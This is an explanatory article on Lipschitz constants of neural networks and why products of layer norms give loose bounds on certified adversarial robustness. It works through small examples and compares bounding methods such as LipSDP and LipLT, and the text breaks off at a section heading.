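# Global and local Lipschitz constants of neural networks, and why limiting weight norms does not secure robustness

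## What a Lipschitz constant measures and how it bounds robustness

The Lipschitz constant of a function limits how fast its output can change when its input changes. If the constant is 5, moving the input by a distance of 1, from any starting point and in any direction, moves the output by at most 5. The constant is named after the mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds, he wrote down a slightly more general form of the condition in 1864 while working on Fourier series.

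Most neural networks have Lipschitz constants too, and researchers care about them largely because image classifiers are easy to fool. A common argument for keeping weights small is only partly correct. In this argument, small weights make each layer stretch its input only a little, so the whole network has a small Lipschitz constant, and therefore a tiny change to a picture cannot change the answer. Some parts follow mathematically, but others fail or hold only under a condition that people tend to leave out, and we need some definitions to tell which are which.

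### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is a picture altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the classifier get it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term. Battista Biggio and others had independently shown the same kind of weakness in support vector machines (an older type of classifier) and neural networks, and treated it as a security problem.

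To prove anything about slight changes, one has to say how to measure them. The usual measures are the $\ell_p$ norms. For a change $\delta$ with coordinates $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_d$,

$$\|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\Big(\sum_i\delta_i^2\Big)^{1/2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean length. The $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms can give very different sizes for the same change. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers, which we can put on a scale from 0 to 1. Shifting every number by 8/255, a common attack size, makes a change with an $\ell_\infty$ norm of about 0.031, an $\ell_2$ norm of about 1.74 and an $\ell_1$ norm of about 96. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 makes a change for which all three norms equal 1. This second change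 is about thirty times larger than the first in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, but about a hundred times smaller in the $\ell_1$ norm.

Robustness is defined relative to a norm and a radius. A classifier is robust at an input $x$ with radius $\varepsilon$ if no change of norm $\varepsilon$ or less alters its prediction. Its robust accuracy at $\varepsilon$ is the share of test points for which it predicts the correct label everywhere within distance $\varepsilon$. Attacks give an upper bound on this share, since a stronger attack may find errors that a weaker one missed.

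### Global and local constants

For a function $f$ and a chosen norm, the global Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)=\sup_{x\neq x'}\frac{\|f(x)-f(x')\|_p}{\|x-x'\|_p}.$$

The "sup" is needed because the ratio may approach its limit without reaching it. The local constant is the same quantity with both inputs restricted to a stated region. For robustness, the natural region is the ball $B(x,r)$ of radius $r$ around one data point $x$, and $\mathrm{Lip}(f;B(x,r))$ denotes the constant there. *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (Liang and Huang, 2020) defines both constants this way. Other authors use slightly different local quantities.

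A local constant cannot exceed the global one, because it is a maximum over fewer pairs, but it can be far smaller. The S-shaped sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-x})$, common in early networks, has a global constant of 1/4, its slope at zero. On the interval from 4 to 6, the curve is nearly flat and its local constant is about 0.018.

As the example illustrates, the Lipschitz constant of a smooth function of one variable on an interval is its steepest slope there. For a smooth function of many variables on a ball, the Jacobian takes the place of the slope. The Jacobian at a point is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. The local constant is the largest factor by which the Jacobian stretches any vector at any point in the ball.

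The Lipschitz constant of a classifier means that of the function that computes its scores. The predicted label has no Lipschitz constant, because it jumps from "cat" to "dog" as the input crosses a boundary, which makes the ratio of output change to input change unbounded.

### The norm of a layer and the product bound

A simple feedforward network alternates two kinds of operation. A linear map multiplies its input by a matrix $W_k$ of weights and adds a fixed vector $b_k$. An activation function $\rho$ then bends the result, number by number; the most familiar is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. With $K$ layers,

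$$f(x)=W_K\,\rho\big(W_{K-1}\,\rho(\cdots\rho(W_1x+b_1)\cdots)+b_{K-1}\big)+b_K.$$

The norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its linear map can stretch a vector. (It has nothing to do with LayerNorm, an operation that rescales the numbers inside many language models.) The added vector $b_k$ plays no part, because it cancels when one subtracts two outputs. For a matrix $A$ the norm has a simple form in each of the usual measures:

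$$\|A\|_1=\max_j\sum_i|A_{ij}|,\qquad \|A\|_\infty=\max_i\sum_j|A_{ij}|,\qquad \|A\|_2=\sigma_{\max}(A).$$

The matrix norm induced by the $\ell_1$ norm is the largest column sum of absolute values, and the one induced by the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest row sum of absolute values. The $\ell_2$ norm induces the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value of the matrix. For the matrix with the single row $(3\;\;4)$, these norms are 4, 7 and 5. A convolutional layer, which slides a small grid of weights across a picture, is also a linear map, so it can be written as a very large matrix that repeats the same few weights. The layer's norm is the norm of that large matrix, not of the small grid.

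Layers combine by a short argument. If $g$ stretches distances by at most $a$ and $h$ stretches them by at most $b$, then applying $g$ and afterwards $h$ stretches them by at most $ab$:

$$\|h(g(x))-h(g(x'))\|\le b\,\|g(x)-g(x')\|\le ab\,\|x-x'\|.$$

Repeating this step through the network gives the constants of all the linear maps times the constants of all the activations. ReLU has constant 1, and so does tanh; the sigmoid has 1/4. When no activation has a constant above 1, the activations drop out and what remains is the product bound:

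$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le\prod_{k=1}^{K}\|W_k\|.$$

Some networks do not fit the formula without changes. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives a constant of about 1.13 for GELU, a popular smooth alternative to ReLU, so a network that uses GELU needs an extra factor for each activation. A residual block adds its input to the output of its inner layers, so its bound is 1 plus the constant of those layers. The dot-product attention layers of language models have no finite global constant, because their sensitivity grows with the size of the input. The argument that small norms bring robustness was developed for feedforward and convolutional image classifiers.

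Computing the product bound requires only the weights. Because the bound multiplies the layers' norms, it can grow quickly with depth. Twenty layers of norm 1.5 give a bound of about 3,300, and twenty layers of norm 2 give more than a million. Keeping every layer's norm low is appealing because any number of layers of norm 1 or less give a bound of at most 1.

### From a margin to a certified radius

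A Lipschitz constant says how much the scores can move. Whether that movement changes the prediction depends on how far ahead the winning class was. Suppose the classifier predicts class $y$ at $x$. The margin is the gap between the winning score and the best of the others:

$$M(x)=f_y(x)-\max_{j\neq y}f_j(x).$$

Now add a change $\delta$ to the input. If the scores have constant $L$, the vector of score changes, $\Delta=f(x+\delta)-f(x)$, has norm at most $L\|\delta\|_p$. To overturn the prediction, some rival $j$ has to close the gap, so $\Delta_j-\Delta_y$ must reach at least $M(x)$. How large can that difference be, given the norm of $\Delta$? Hölder's inequality gives the answer,

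$$\Delta_j-\Delta_y\le 2^{1/q}\,\|\Delta\|_p\le 2^{1/q}L\,\|\delta\|_p,$$

where $q$ is the conjugate of $p$, the number for which $1/p+1/q=1$. The factor $2^{1/q}$ is the $q$-norm of a vector with one entry of $1$, one of $-1$ and zeros elsewhere. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

$$\|\delta\|_p<\frac{M(x)}{2^{1/q}L}.$$

The right-hand side is a certified radius, a distance within which the prediction provably stays the same. This result is the central theorem in the tutorial by Brau and colleagues.

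The root of 2 appears because the top score can fall while a competing score rises. If the scores can change by at most $r$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, one can rise by $r$ while another falls by $r$, which closes a gap of $2r$. This matches the factor of 2 obtained from $p=\infty$ and $q=1$. In the $\ell_1$ norm, the sizes of the two changes must sum to at most $r$, so they close a gap of only $r$ and the factor is 1. The Euclidean case lies between them, with a factor of $\sqrt2$.

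The derivation compares $x$ only with nearby points, so $L$ need not be global. The local constant on a ball of radius $r$ around $x$ is enough, provided that the certified radius does not exceed $r$. Since the local constant is at most the global one, using it can only improve the certificate within that ball, but this requires knowing the local constant.

Once the constant is available, a certificate requires only one evaluation of the network. It guarantees that the prediction at $x$ stays the same throughout the certified ball, even if that prediction is wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test points that the network classifies correctly and with a certified radius of at least $\varepsilon$. This is a lower bound on robust accuracy and can be far below it. Brau and colleagues point out that a network may be hard to fool even when there is no way to prove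 it, while a linear classifier is trivial to certify but may have margins so small that the certificate is of little use.

### Why a constant means nothing without the margin

A linear classifier with two inputs shows the whole mechanism. Let its score be

$$s(x)=3x_1+4x_2,$$

and let it predict one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. In the Euclidean norm the constant is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. With only one score there is no rival that can rise while the leader falls, so the root of 2 disappears and the certified radius is just the size of the score divided by the constant. The point $(0.4,\,0.2)$ has score $1.2+0.8=2$, and its certified radius is $2/5=0.4$.

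The certificate is exact in this example because the linear score falls at the full rate of 5 per unit all the way to the boundary. Moving 0.4 from $(0.4,\,0.2)$ in the direction of steepest descent, $(-3,-4)/5$, leads to $(0.16,\,-0.12)$, where the score is $0.48-0.48=0$. A network's scores usually fall more slowly than the maximum rate given by its Lipschitz constant for at least part of the way, so the true distance to the boundary is larger than the certified distance.

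The radius depends on the norm. This score has a constant of 7 and a radius of 2/7, or about 0.29, for $\ell_\infty$ changes, and a constant of 4 and a radius of 0.5 for $\ell_1$ changes.

The general formula gives the same radius when each class has its own score, $s/2$ and $-s/2$. The margin at the point is still 2, and the pair of scores has the Euclidean Lipschitz constant $5/\sqrt2$. Multiplying this constant by $\sqrt2$ gives 5, and dividing the margin by 5 gives a radius of 0.4.

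Multiplying the score by 10 gives $30x_1+40x_2$, which has a Lipschitz constant of 50. The boundary doesn't move, so every point in the plane gets the same prediction as before. The score at $(0.4,\,0.2)$ rises from 2 to 20, so the certified radius is still $20/50=0.4$. Judging the classifiers by their Lipschitz constants alone would wrongly suggest that the new one is ten times as sensitive. Dividing the original score by 10 lowers the constant to 0.5 but leaves the classifier exactly as easy to fool.

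The same is true of deep networks, since multiplying the last layer's weights and bias by any positive number multiplies all scores, all margins and the Lipschitz constant by the same number. A classifier's robustness should therefore be judged by the ratio of margin to constant, not by either alone. A standard network can have a much larger margin at an image than a network with a controlled constant, yet lose that margin after a far smaller change to the image.

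Bartlett (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, arrived at the same ratio while working on a different problem, predicting how well a network will do on new data. The paper tracks the Lipschitz constant, measured as the product of spectral norms, while AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, trains on CIFAR-10. The constant kept growing after the excess risk, a measure of how much worse the network does on new data, had levelled off. The constant alone was therefore a misleading measure of complexity, so Bartlett divided it by the margin.

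### The argument from layer norms to robustness

Much work on robustness has nevertheless concentrated on the norms of layers, which are easy to measure and to push down in training. Liang and Huang set out the reasoning that one needs in order to blame large norms for fragility:

large layer norms → a large global constant → large local constants near the data → scores that change so sharply near the data that predictions change → less robustness.

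They dispute the first two arrows. Large norms need not produce a large global constant, and a large global constant may come from regions without data. The rescaled linear classifier shows that a later arrow can also fail. Its local constant rises from 5 to 50 around every point, but changing its predictions takes the same size of perturbation as before. A small perturbation can change a prediction only if the margin is small relative to the local constant.

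None of this touches the argument in the other direction. The three quantities stand in a fixed order,

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f;B(x,r))\;\le\;\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\le\;\prod_{k}\|W_k\|,$$

and a small number on the right forces the other two to be small. Put the product into the certificate in place of $L$ and the result is still a valid certified radius, only a more cautious one. So a product bound that is small enough relative to the margin proves robustness, with no assumption about the data and no attack left untried. Designers of 1-Lipschitz networks, which have a global constant of at most 1 by construction, rely on exactly this, and they then train for large margins.

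A large upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant does not show that the network is sensitive to small input changes, because the bound can be very loose. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports a bound of $9.67\times10^{12}$ for GoogleNet, an image classifier, while the largest ratio of output change to input change among sampled inputs was 0.0484.

After finding that imperceptible changes to an input could fool their networks, Szegedy and colleagues looked for an explanation in the layers. They bounded how much each layer could stretch a change in its input, then multiplied the bounds to get one for the whole network. The layer bounds for AlexNet were large, which was consistent with the observed instability. But they already noted that large bounds do not imply that adversarial examples exist, although small enough bounds rule them out.

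That leaves two claims in doubt. One is that large norms make a network fragile. The other is that norm penalties (terms or projections in training that shrink the weights or the layer norms) reduce the norms enough to matter. The practical case for these penalties depends on the second claim, and an example shows why it is not obvious. Suppose a network has a Euclidean margin of 2 at some picture and a product bound of 1,000. The certified radius is $2/(1000\sqrt2)$, about 0.0014. If a penalty reduces the product to 100 without changing the margin, the radius rises to 0.014. To certify a radius of 0.1, the product would have to fall to about 14. But if the penalty achieved its tenfold reduction by shrinking the scores, so that the margin is now 0.2, the certified radius is still 0.0014. The network may still have become harder or easier to fool, but we cannot tell which from the norms alone.

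## Why multiplying layer norms overstates the global constant

Liang and Huang prove in Proposition 1 that a ReLU network can have a global constant of 0 while the norm of every layer is arbitrarily large. It is therefore wrong to argue that large layer norms cause fragility by assuming that they imply a large global constant.

The proof rests on two consecutive diagonal layers that have no nonzero entry in the same position, for example

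$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}t&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&t\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first layer turns $(x_1,x_2)$ into $(tx_1,0)$, and ReLU keeps the second coordinate at 0. The second layer then multiplies the first coordinate by 0 and the second by $t$, so the output is $(0,0)$ for every input and the global Lipschitz constant is 0. But each layer has norm $t$, so the product bound is $t^2$. The output remains zero if we add diagonal layers without biases before or after these two, however large the norms of the added layers are.

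A network that always outputs zero is useless, and Liang and Huang acknowledge that their example is very simple. But the same thing happens in a network that passes its input on:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

A two-layer network can multiply $x_1$ by 10 and $x_2$ by 0.1 in its first layer, then reverse both scalings in its second. With a ReLU in between, the network computes $(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1),\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$, which has Lipschitz constant 1. Each layer has norm 10, so the product bound is 100. Replacing 10 and 0.1 with 1,000 and 0.001 raises the bound to a million without changing the function.

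### Where the slack comes from

For a single linear map followed by an activation, the product bound is exact for almost every square weight matrix. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves this and shows how the bound becomes loose once a second linear map follows. The looseness has several separate causes, which can all occur in the same network.

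A layer's norm describes only the direction that the layer stretches most, so the norms of two layers multiply exactly only if the most stretched direction coming out of the first is also the direction that the second stretches most. Suppose one layer stretches changes by 10 along a single direction and removes everything else, and the next does the same along a direction at an angle $\theta$ to the first. With no activation in between, the two together stretch changes by at most $100\,|\cos\theta|$, which is 100 if the directions agree, 50 at an angle of 60 degrees and 0 at a right angle. In a layer with 100 units, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.1, which would reduce the combined stretch to about 10.

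**ReLU units that are never on together.** The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $|x|$ and has constant 1. Its input weights are 1 and −1 and its output weights are 1 and 1, so each layer has norm $\sqrt2$ and the product bound is 2. The bound allows both units to respond at full slope to the same change, but whenever one is on, the other is off. Kuang and colleagues give a more drastic case,

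$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(1000x),\qquad z=\mathrm{ReLU}(-1000y).$$

Since $y$ is never negative, the second unit never receives a positive input and always outputs 0. The global Lipschitz constant is therefore 0, even though the product bound is a million.

**Biases.** Consider

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-b).$$

The product bound is again 2 for every $b$. If $b=0$, the two terms cancel and the constant is 0. If $b=1$, the output rises with slope 1 between $x=0$ and $x=1$ and is flat elsewhere, so the constant is 1. The bias sets the point at which a unit switches on, but the product bound does not depend on it. Kuang and colleagues extend this to $d$ units, combined in pairs of this kind, which gives a product bound of $d$. When all biases are equal, everything cancels and the constant is 0. When the two units of every pair switch on at different points, all pairs rise or fall together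 and the constant is $d/2$. The two networks have identical weights, so any bound that uses only the weights must be at least $d/2$ for both.

**Rescaling.** ReLU satisfies $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x)=\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for every positive $\alpha$. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. For example, the global Lipschitz constant of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ and its product bound are both $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. Rescaling only the first unit this way gives the first layer a norm of 1,000 and the second a norm just above 1, so the product bound rises to about 1,000 while the constant stays the same. Kuang and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent version with a product bound as large as one likes.

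The diagonal pair with entries 10 and 0.1 is also an example of this, since it is a rescaled version of a network with two identity matrices. Rescaling a hidden unit doesn't change the scores, the margins or the constant, whereas rescaling the last layer, as in the linear classifier earlier, multiplied all three. A layer's norm therefore depends partly on which of many equivalent sets of weights the network has, which is one reason to be careful when comparing the norms of two trained networks.

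### How slack compounds with depth

Overestimates multiply across layers, so a bound that is too high by a factor of 2 at each of 20 layers is about a million times too high overall. A 20-layer network made by stacking ten copies of the diagonal pair, with a ReLU after each layer, still has a constant of 1, because ReLU doesn't change a number that is already nonnegative. The product bound for this network is $100^{10}=10^{20}$.

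One might suspect that only contrived weights behave like this, but random weights do too. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, study networks with one output and random Gaussian weights, scaled roughly as practitioners scale them before training. For very wide networks without biases, they prove that with high probability the Euclidean constant is of the order

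$$\sqrt{d\,\ln(eL)},$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs and $L$ the number of hidden layers. The upper and lower bounds match up to a fixed factor. Going from 1 hidden layer to 21 multiplies this expression by only about 2. The product bound grows far faster. By a standard result on random matrices, each large square layer in such a network has a norm close to $2\sqrt2$, so the 20 extra layers multiply the product bound by about $8^{10}$, roughly a billion.

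The weights are scaled so that a layer and its ReLU together preserve a vector's squared length on average. Some directions are stretched by 2.8, but the next matrix is independent of the previous one, so nothing makes it stretch the same change again. For biases from a broad class of distributions, Dirksen and colleagues prove an upper bound that grows with the square root of the depth, far slower than exponentially, and only very slowly with the width. These results describe networks before training. Training could align the directions that successive layers stretch, so we also need measurements on trained networks.

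### How tighter global bounds work

Computing the exact constant is intractable for large networks, so researchers look for tighter upper bounds that are still practical to compute. The simplest approach uses rescaling. All rescaled versions of a ReLU network compute the same function, so the product bound from any one of them holds for all, and one can search for the version with the smallest product. Kuang and colleagues do this with an ordinary optimiser.

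SeqLip, a method that Aladin Virmaux and Kevin Scaman published in 2018, accounts for misalignment between the directions that neighbouring layers stretch. For each pair of layers, it calculates how well these directions could line up if every activation between them could have any slope from 0 to 1. It treats each pair separately and ignores the biases. In the worst case for a pair, each unit between the layers is either on or off. Every added unit doubles the number of combinations, so wide layers require approximations.

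**LipSDP**, from 2019, uses the fact that ReLU never reverses a change. If the input to a unit changes by $h$ and its output by $u$, then $u$ lies between 0 and $h$, and therefore

$$u\,(h-u)\ge0.$$

The product bound uses only the weaker fact that $|u|\le|h|$. The difference matters when units have opposite signs, as in Kuang and colleagues' example $\sigma(\mu x)-\sigma(\lambda x)$, where $\mu>\lambda>0$. Its Lipschitz constant can be as large as $\mu+\lambda$ if the slope of the activation $\sigma$ can be anything from −1 to 1, but is at most $\mu$ if the slope stays between 0 and 1.

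LipSDP writes down one such inequality for every unit, gives each a nonnegative weight, and searches for the weights that prove the smallest overall bound. In the example with the bias, let $h$ be the change in $x$, and let $u$ and $v$ be the changes in the outputs of the two units. Then

$$(u-v)^2=h^2-(h-u-v)^2-2u(h-u)-2v(h-v).$$

One can check this by multiplying out. None of the three subtracted terms can be negative, so $|u-v|\le|h|$, which proves that the constant is at most 1, half the product bound. However, this bound does not depend on $b$, and LipSDP still gives 1 when $b=0$ and the true constant is 0.

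For a real network, finding the weights means solving a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. LipSDP puts all layers into a single large matrix. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) describes such methods as limited to small models. Rescaling does not affect the result when every unit has its own weight, but it can in a variant with one weight per layer.

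**ECLipsE**, from 2024, starts from the same inequalities and breaks the large program into one smaller program per layer. Multiplying norms carries a single number from each layer to the next. ECLipsE carries a matrix, which describes how far a change can reach in each direction. In the diagonal pair, a change $(h_1,h_2)$ in the input becomes a change $(u_1,u_2)$ after the first layer and its ReLU, with

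$$\frac{u_1^2}{100}+100\,u_2^2\;\le\;h_1^2+h_2^2.$$

An input change of length 1 ends up inside the ellipse $0.01u_1^2 + 100u_2^2 \le 1$, which reaches 10 in one direction and 0.1 in the other. The second layer turns $(u_1,u_2)$ into $(0.1u_1,\,10u_2)$, whose squared length is the left-hand side of that inequality. The output change therefore has length at most 1, which proves the correct constant, 1. ECLipsE does not use the biases either.

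**LipLT**, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduce in the 2023 paper, avoids semidefinite programs. It splits ReLU into a linear part and a remainder, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\tfrac12x+\tfrac12|x|$, where the remainder has constant 1/2. For a network with one hidden layer this gives

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le\tfrac12\,\|W_2W_1\|+\tfrac12\,\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|.$$

The first term uses the norm of the actual matrix product, so it shrinks when weights cancel or fail to line up. The second term is half the product bound. Fazlyab and colleagues prove that the sum never exceeds the product bound. In a deeper network, the method needs a norm for every run of consecutive layers, so the number of norms grows with the square of the depth, although graphics processors can compute many of them in parallel. The remainder limits how much LipLT can improve on the product bound. In a plain ReLU network, the LipLT bound cannot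 be smaller than the product bound halved once for each hidden layer.

Working out the bounds for the small examples gives the following values:

| Network | Product bound | LipLT | LipSDP | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(t, 0), then diag(0, t) | t² | t²/2 | 0 | 0 |
| diag(10, 0.1), then diag(0.1, 10) | 100 | 50.5 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − b), b ≠ 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
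| ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − b), b = 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ReLU(1000x₁)/1000 + ReLU(x₂) | about 1,000 | about 501 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| ReLU(−1000 ReLU(1000x)) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

No method in the table improves on the product bound in the last row. The same weights would give a constant of a million if the outer unit had a large positive bias, so a method can only do better by accounting for the values that reach each unit. According to Kuang and colleagues, a method that Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler published in October 2026 removes some of this slack by wrapping an exponential-time algorithm around semidefinite programming.

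### Measured gaps

The true constant is usually unknown, so researchers measure the gap by comparing the product bound with an estimate. If the estimate is a tighter upper bound, it may itself be too high, and the comparison would then understate the gap. Using the largest ratio found among sampled inputs, as in the GoogleNet comparison above, may overstate the gap because inputs that weren't sampled could give a larger ratio.

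Published figures for the gap vary so widely that it makes little sense to speak of a typical one. Kuang and colleagues cite a factor of about $10^2$ from a 2018 paper by Huan Zhang and others, and factors above $10^{20}$ from the 2019 paper that introduced LipSDP.

Their own measurement found a much smaller overstatement. They trained a ReLU network with three weight layers and 100 units in each hidden layer on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, until it reached 97% test accuracy. The product bound was 26.78. Searching for the best rescaling lowered it to 21.94 in 31 seconds, and ECLipsE gave 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds. The product bound was about 50% above the best available bound, and rescaling alone removed a little over half of that excess. When they trained with an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight, the semidefinite bounds were barely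 tighter than the rescaled product. However, this network is shallow, so the slack has few layers over which to compound.

Fazlyab and colleagues compared LipLT with the product bound on deeper convolutional networks that they had trained using LipLT. The table shows $\sqrt2$ times each bound, and dividing the margin by this quantity gives a certified radius. Tiny-ImageNet contains small photographs in many more classes than CIFAR-10.

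| Data | Layers | From the product bound | From LipLT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 2,760 | 420 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 140 | 23 | 6.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10 | 2,057 | 60 | 34 |

The bound can also be tightened at the output, because a certificate depends only on how fast the difference between two class scores can change. Bounding that difference directly, instead of bounding the whole vector of scores and multiplying by $\sqrt2$, lowered the average LipLT figure on MNIST from 420 to 64. In an MNIST test at a Euclidean radius of 1.58, the product bound certified barely 1% of the points, while LipLT certified a large share of them for the same network.

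### What happens when training penalises the bound

Defenders of the product bound can reasonably reply that most of the loose examples come from networks that nobody trained to have a tight bound. Many different weights give nearly the same function, so training might be able to lower the bound without changing the function much.

Kuang and colleagues prove that this works in a simplified setting. They consider a network of square matrices without activations, whose product must be the identity:

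$$W_LW_{L-1}\cdots W_1=I.$$

The true constant is 1, so the product of the norms, $K$, is at least 1. They show that $K=1$ exactly when every matrix has condition number 1, meaning it stretches all directions equally. The layers before the last one multiply to the inverse of $W_L$, so the product of their norms is at least the norm of that inverse. $K$ is therefore at least the norm of $W_L$ times the norm of its inverse, which is the condition number of $W_L$. Condition numbers are at least 1, so if $K=1$, the condition number of $W_L$ must be 1. The same argument then applies to the remaining layers. Conversely, a matrix with condition number 1 is a scaled rotation or reflection, and the norm of a product of such matrices equals the product of their norms. Minimising the product bound in this setting therefore makes it equal to the true constant. The diagonal pair, with its ReLU removed,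 is far from that minimum because both of its matrices have condition number 100.

The theorem deals with misaligned directions and uneven scaling. Linear networks have no units that switch off, and their biases cannot affect the constant, so it has no bearing on the other two sources of slack. To deal with those, Kuang and colleagues replace ReLU with a pair of outputs, $\cos x$ and $\sin x$. The squares of the two slopes always add up to 1, so no unit ever goes dead. Biases become ordinary weights, because

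$$\sin(x+b)=\sin b\,\cos x+\cos b\,\sin x.$$

If two shifted sine waves cancel, the combined weights are zero and so is their norm. During training, the method adds a multiple of the product bound to the loss. It raises the multiplier when the bound is above its target and lowers it when the bound is below.

They tested this on MNIST with ten limits on the constant, from 10 to 100. The competing methods included Sandwich, whose layers satisfy LipSDP's conditions by construction, and CPL, whose residual blocks cannot stretch distances. The table gives the training loss at four of the limits, and a lower loss means a closer fit to the training data.

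| Limit on the constant | Sandwich | CPL | ReLU with penalty | Cosine and sine with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 21.5 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 59.9 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 100 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

The new activation had the lowest loss at seven of the ten limits, and CPL had the lowest at the three strictest. This is indirect evidence about how tight the methods' bounds are. A method with a looser bound has to keep its network's true constant further below the limit, which should make the data harder to fit, but the activation also affects how well a network fits. Ordinary ReLU with the same penalty did much worse at strict limits. At a limit of 10 its loss was more than seven times that of Sandwich, and it was lower than Sandwich's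 only at limits of 59.9 and above. So penalising the product bound does not by itself make ReLU networks competitive at strict limits. The methods differed little in classification, with test accuracy between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every limit.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, directly measured how tight the product bound is. They give a classifier an extra output for "not certified". Its score is the highest that any rival class could reach within the attack radius, relative to the predicted class, if the scores changed as fast as the product bound allows. Training rewards the network only when the correct class beats this score too, so it keeps pushing the bound down relative to the margin. After training, they searched for inputs that made the ratio of output change to input change as large as possible, first across the whole input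 space and then within the attack radius of each test image.

| Data | Product bound | Largest ratio found anywhere | Share of the bound | Average of the largest ratios found near test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3 | 1.9 | 83% | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.8 | 11.0 | 70% | 3.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12.5 | 5.9 | 47% | 0.8 |

The true constant lies between the first two numbers in each row, so the product bound is too high by a factor of at most about 2.1, and on MNIST by at most 1.2. For networks with standard training, Leino and colleagues report product bounds several orders of magnitude larger, and those bounds may also exceed the true constants by orders of magnitude. They estimate that even the smaller gap on CIFAR-10 limits certified accuracy, which would rise from 58% to 64% if the lower number were used.

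Some of the tightness may come from the activation. Leino and colleagues used MinMax, which sorts its inputs in pairs and never switches a unit off, so their results do not show that the bound would become as tight for a ReLU network. The training objective matters too. Fazlyab and colleagues trained their networks against the LipLT bound rather than the product bound, and their product bounds remained 6 to 34 times larger than the LipLT values. Training seems to tighten the bound it penalises, but not necessarily other bounds.

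The layer norms can be a good guide to the global constant in a network trained against its product bound, but they may be almost useless for estimating it in an ordinary network. Even in the networks of Leino and colleagues, the largest ratios they could find near test images averaged only 6% to 35% of the product bound, so the scores seemed to change much more slowly around the data than the global figure would suggest.

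## How a robust network can have a large global constant

A function's global constant depends on its steepest place, wherever that is, while robustness depends only on what happens around the data. A classifier with a single input shows how far the two can drift apart. One class lies at $x\ge1$, the other at $x\le-1$, and the score is $kx$, clipped to the range from −1 to 1:

$$f_k(x)=\max\big(-1,\ \min(1,\ kx)\big).$$

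A positive score means the first class and a negative score the second. A small ReLU network computes this function exactly, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(kx+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(kx-1)-1$. Its decision boundary is at 0 for every positive $k$, so all these networks make the same predictions.

With $k=100$, the global constant is 100. The score at $x=1$ is 1, so the global certificate is $1/100=0.01$, although the boundary is a distance of 1 away. The score rises only between −0.01 and 0.01 and is flat everywhere else. The local constant is therefore 0 on any ball around $x=1$ with a radius below 0.99, which proves that the prediction cannot change there.

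With $k=1$, the global constant is 1 and the certificate at $x=1$ is 1, which is exact. No function with scores of −1 and 1 at these two points can have a smaller constant, because it must rise by 2 over a distance of 2.

Both networks have a score of 1 at $x=1$, so the margin stays the same while the global constant grows a hundredfold, and the classifier is exactly as hard to fool as before. This differs from the earlier rescaling, where the margin grew along with the constant.

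### Four quantities that authors call local

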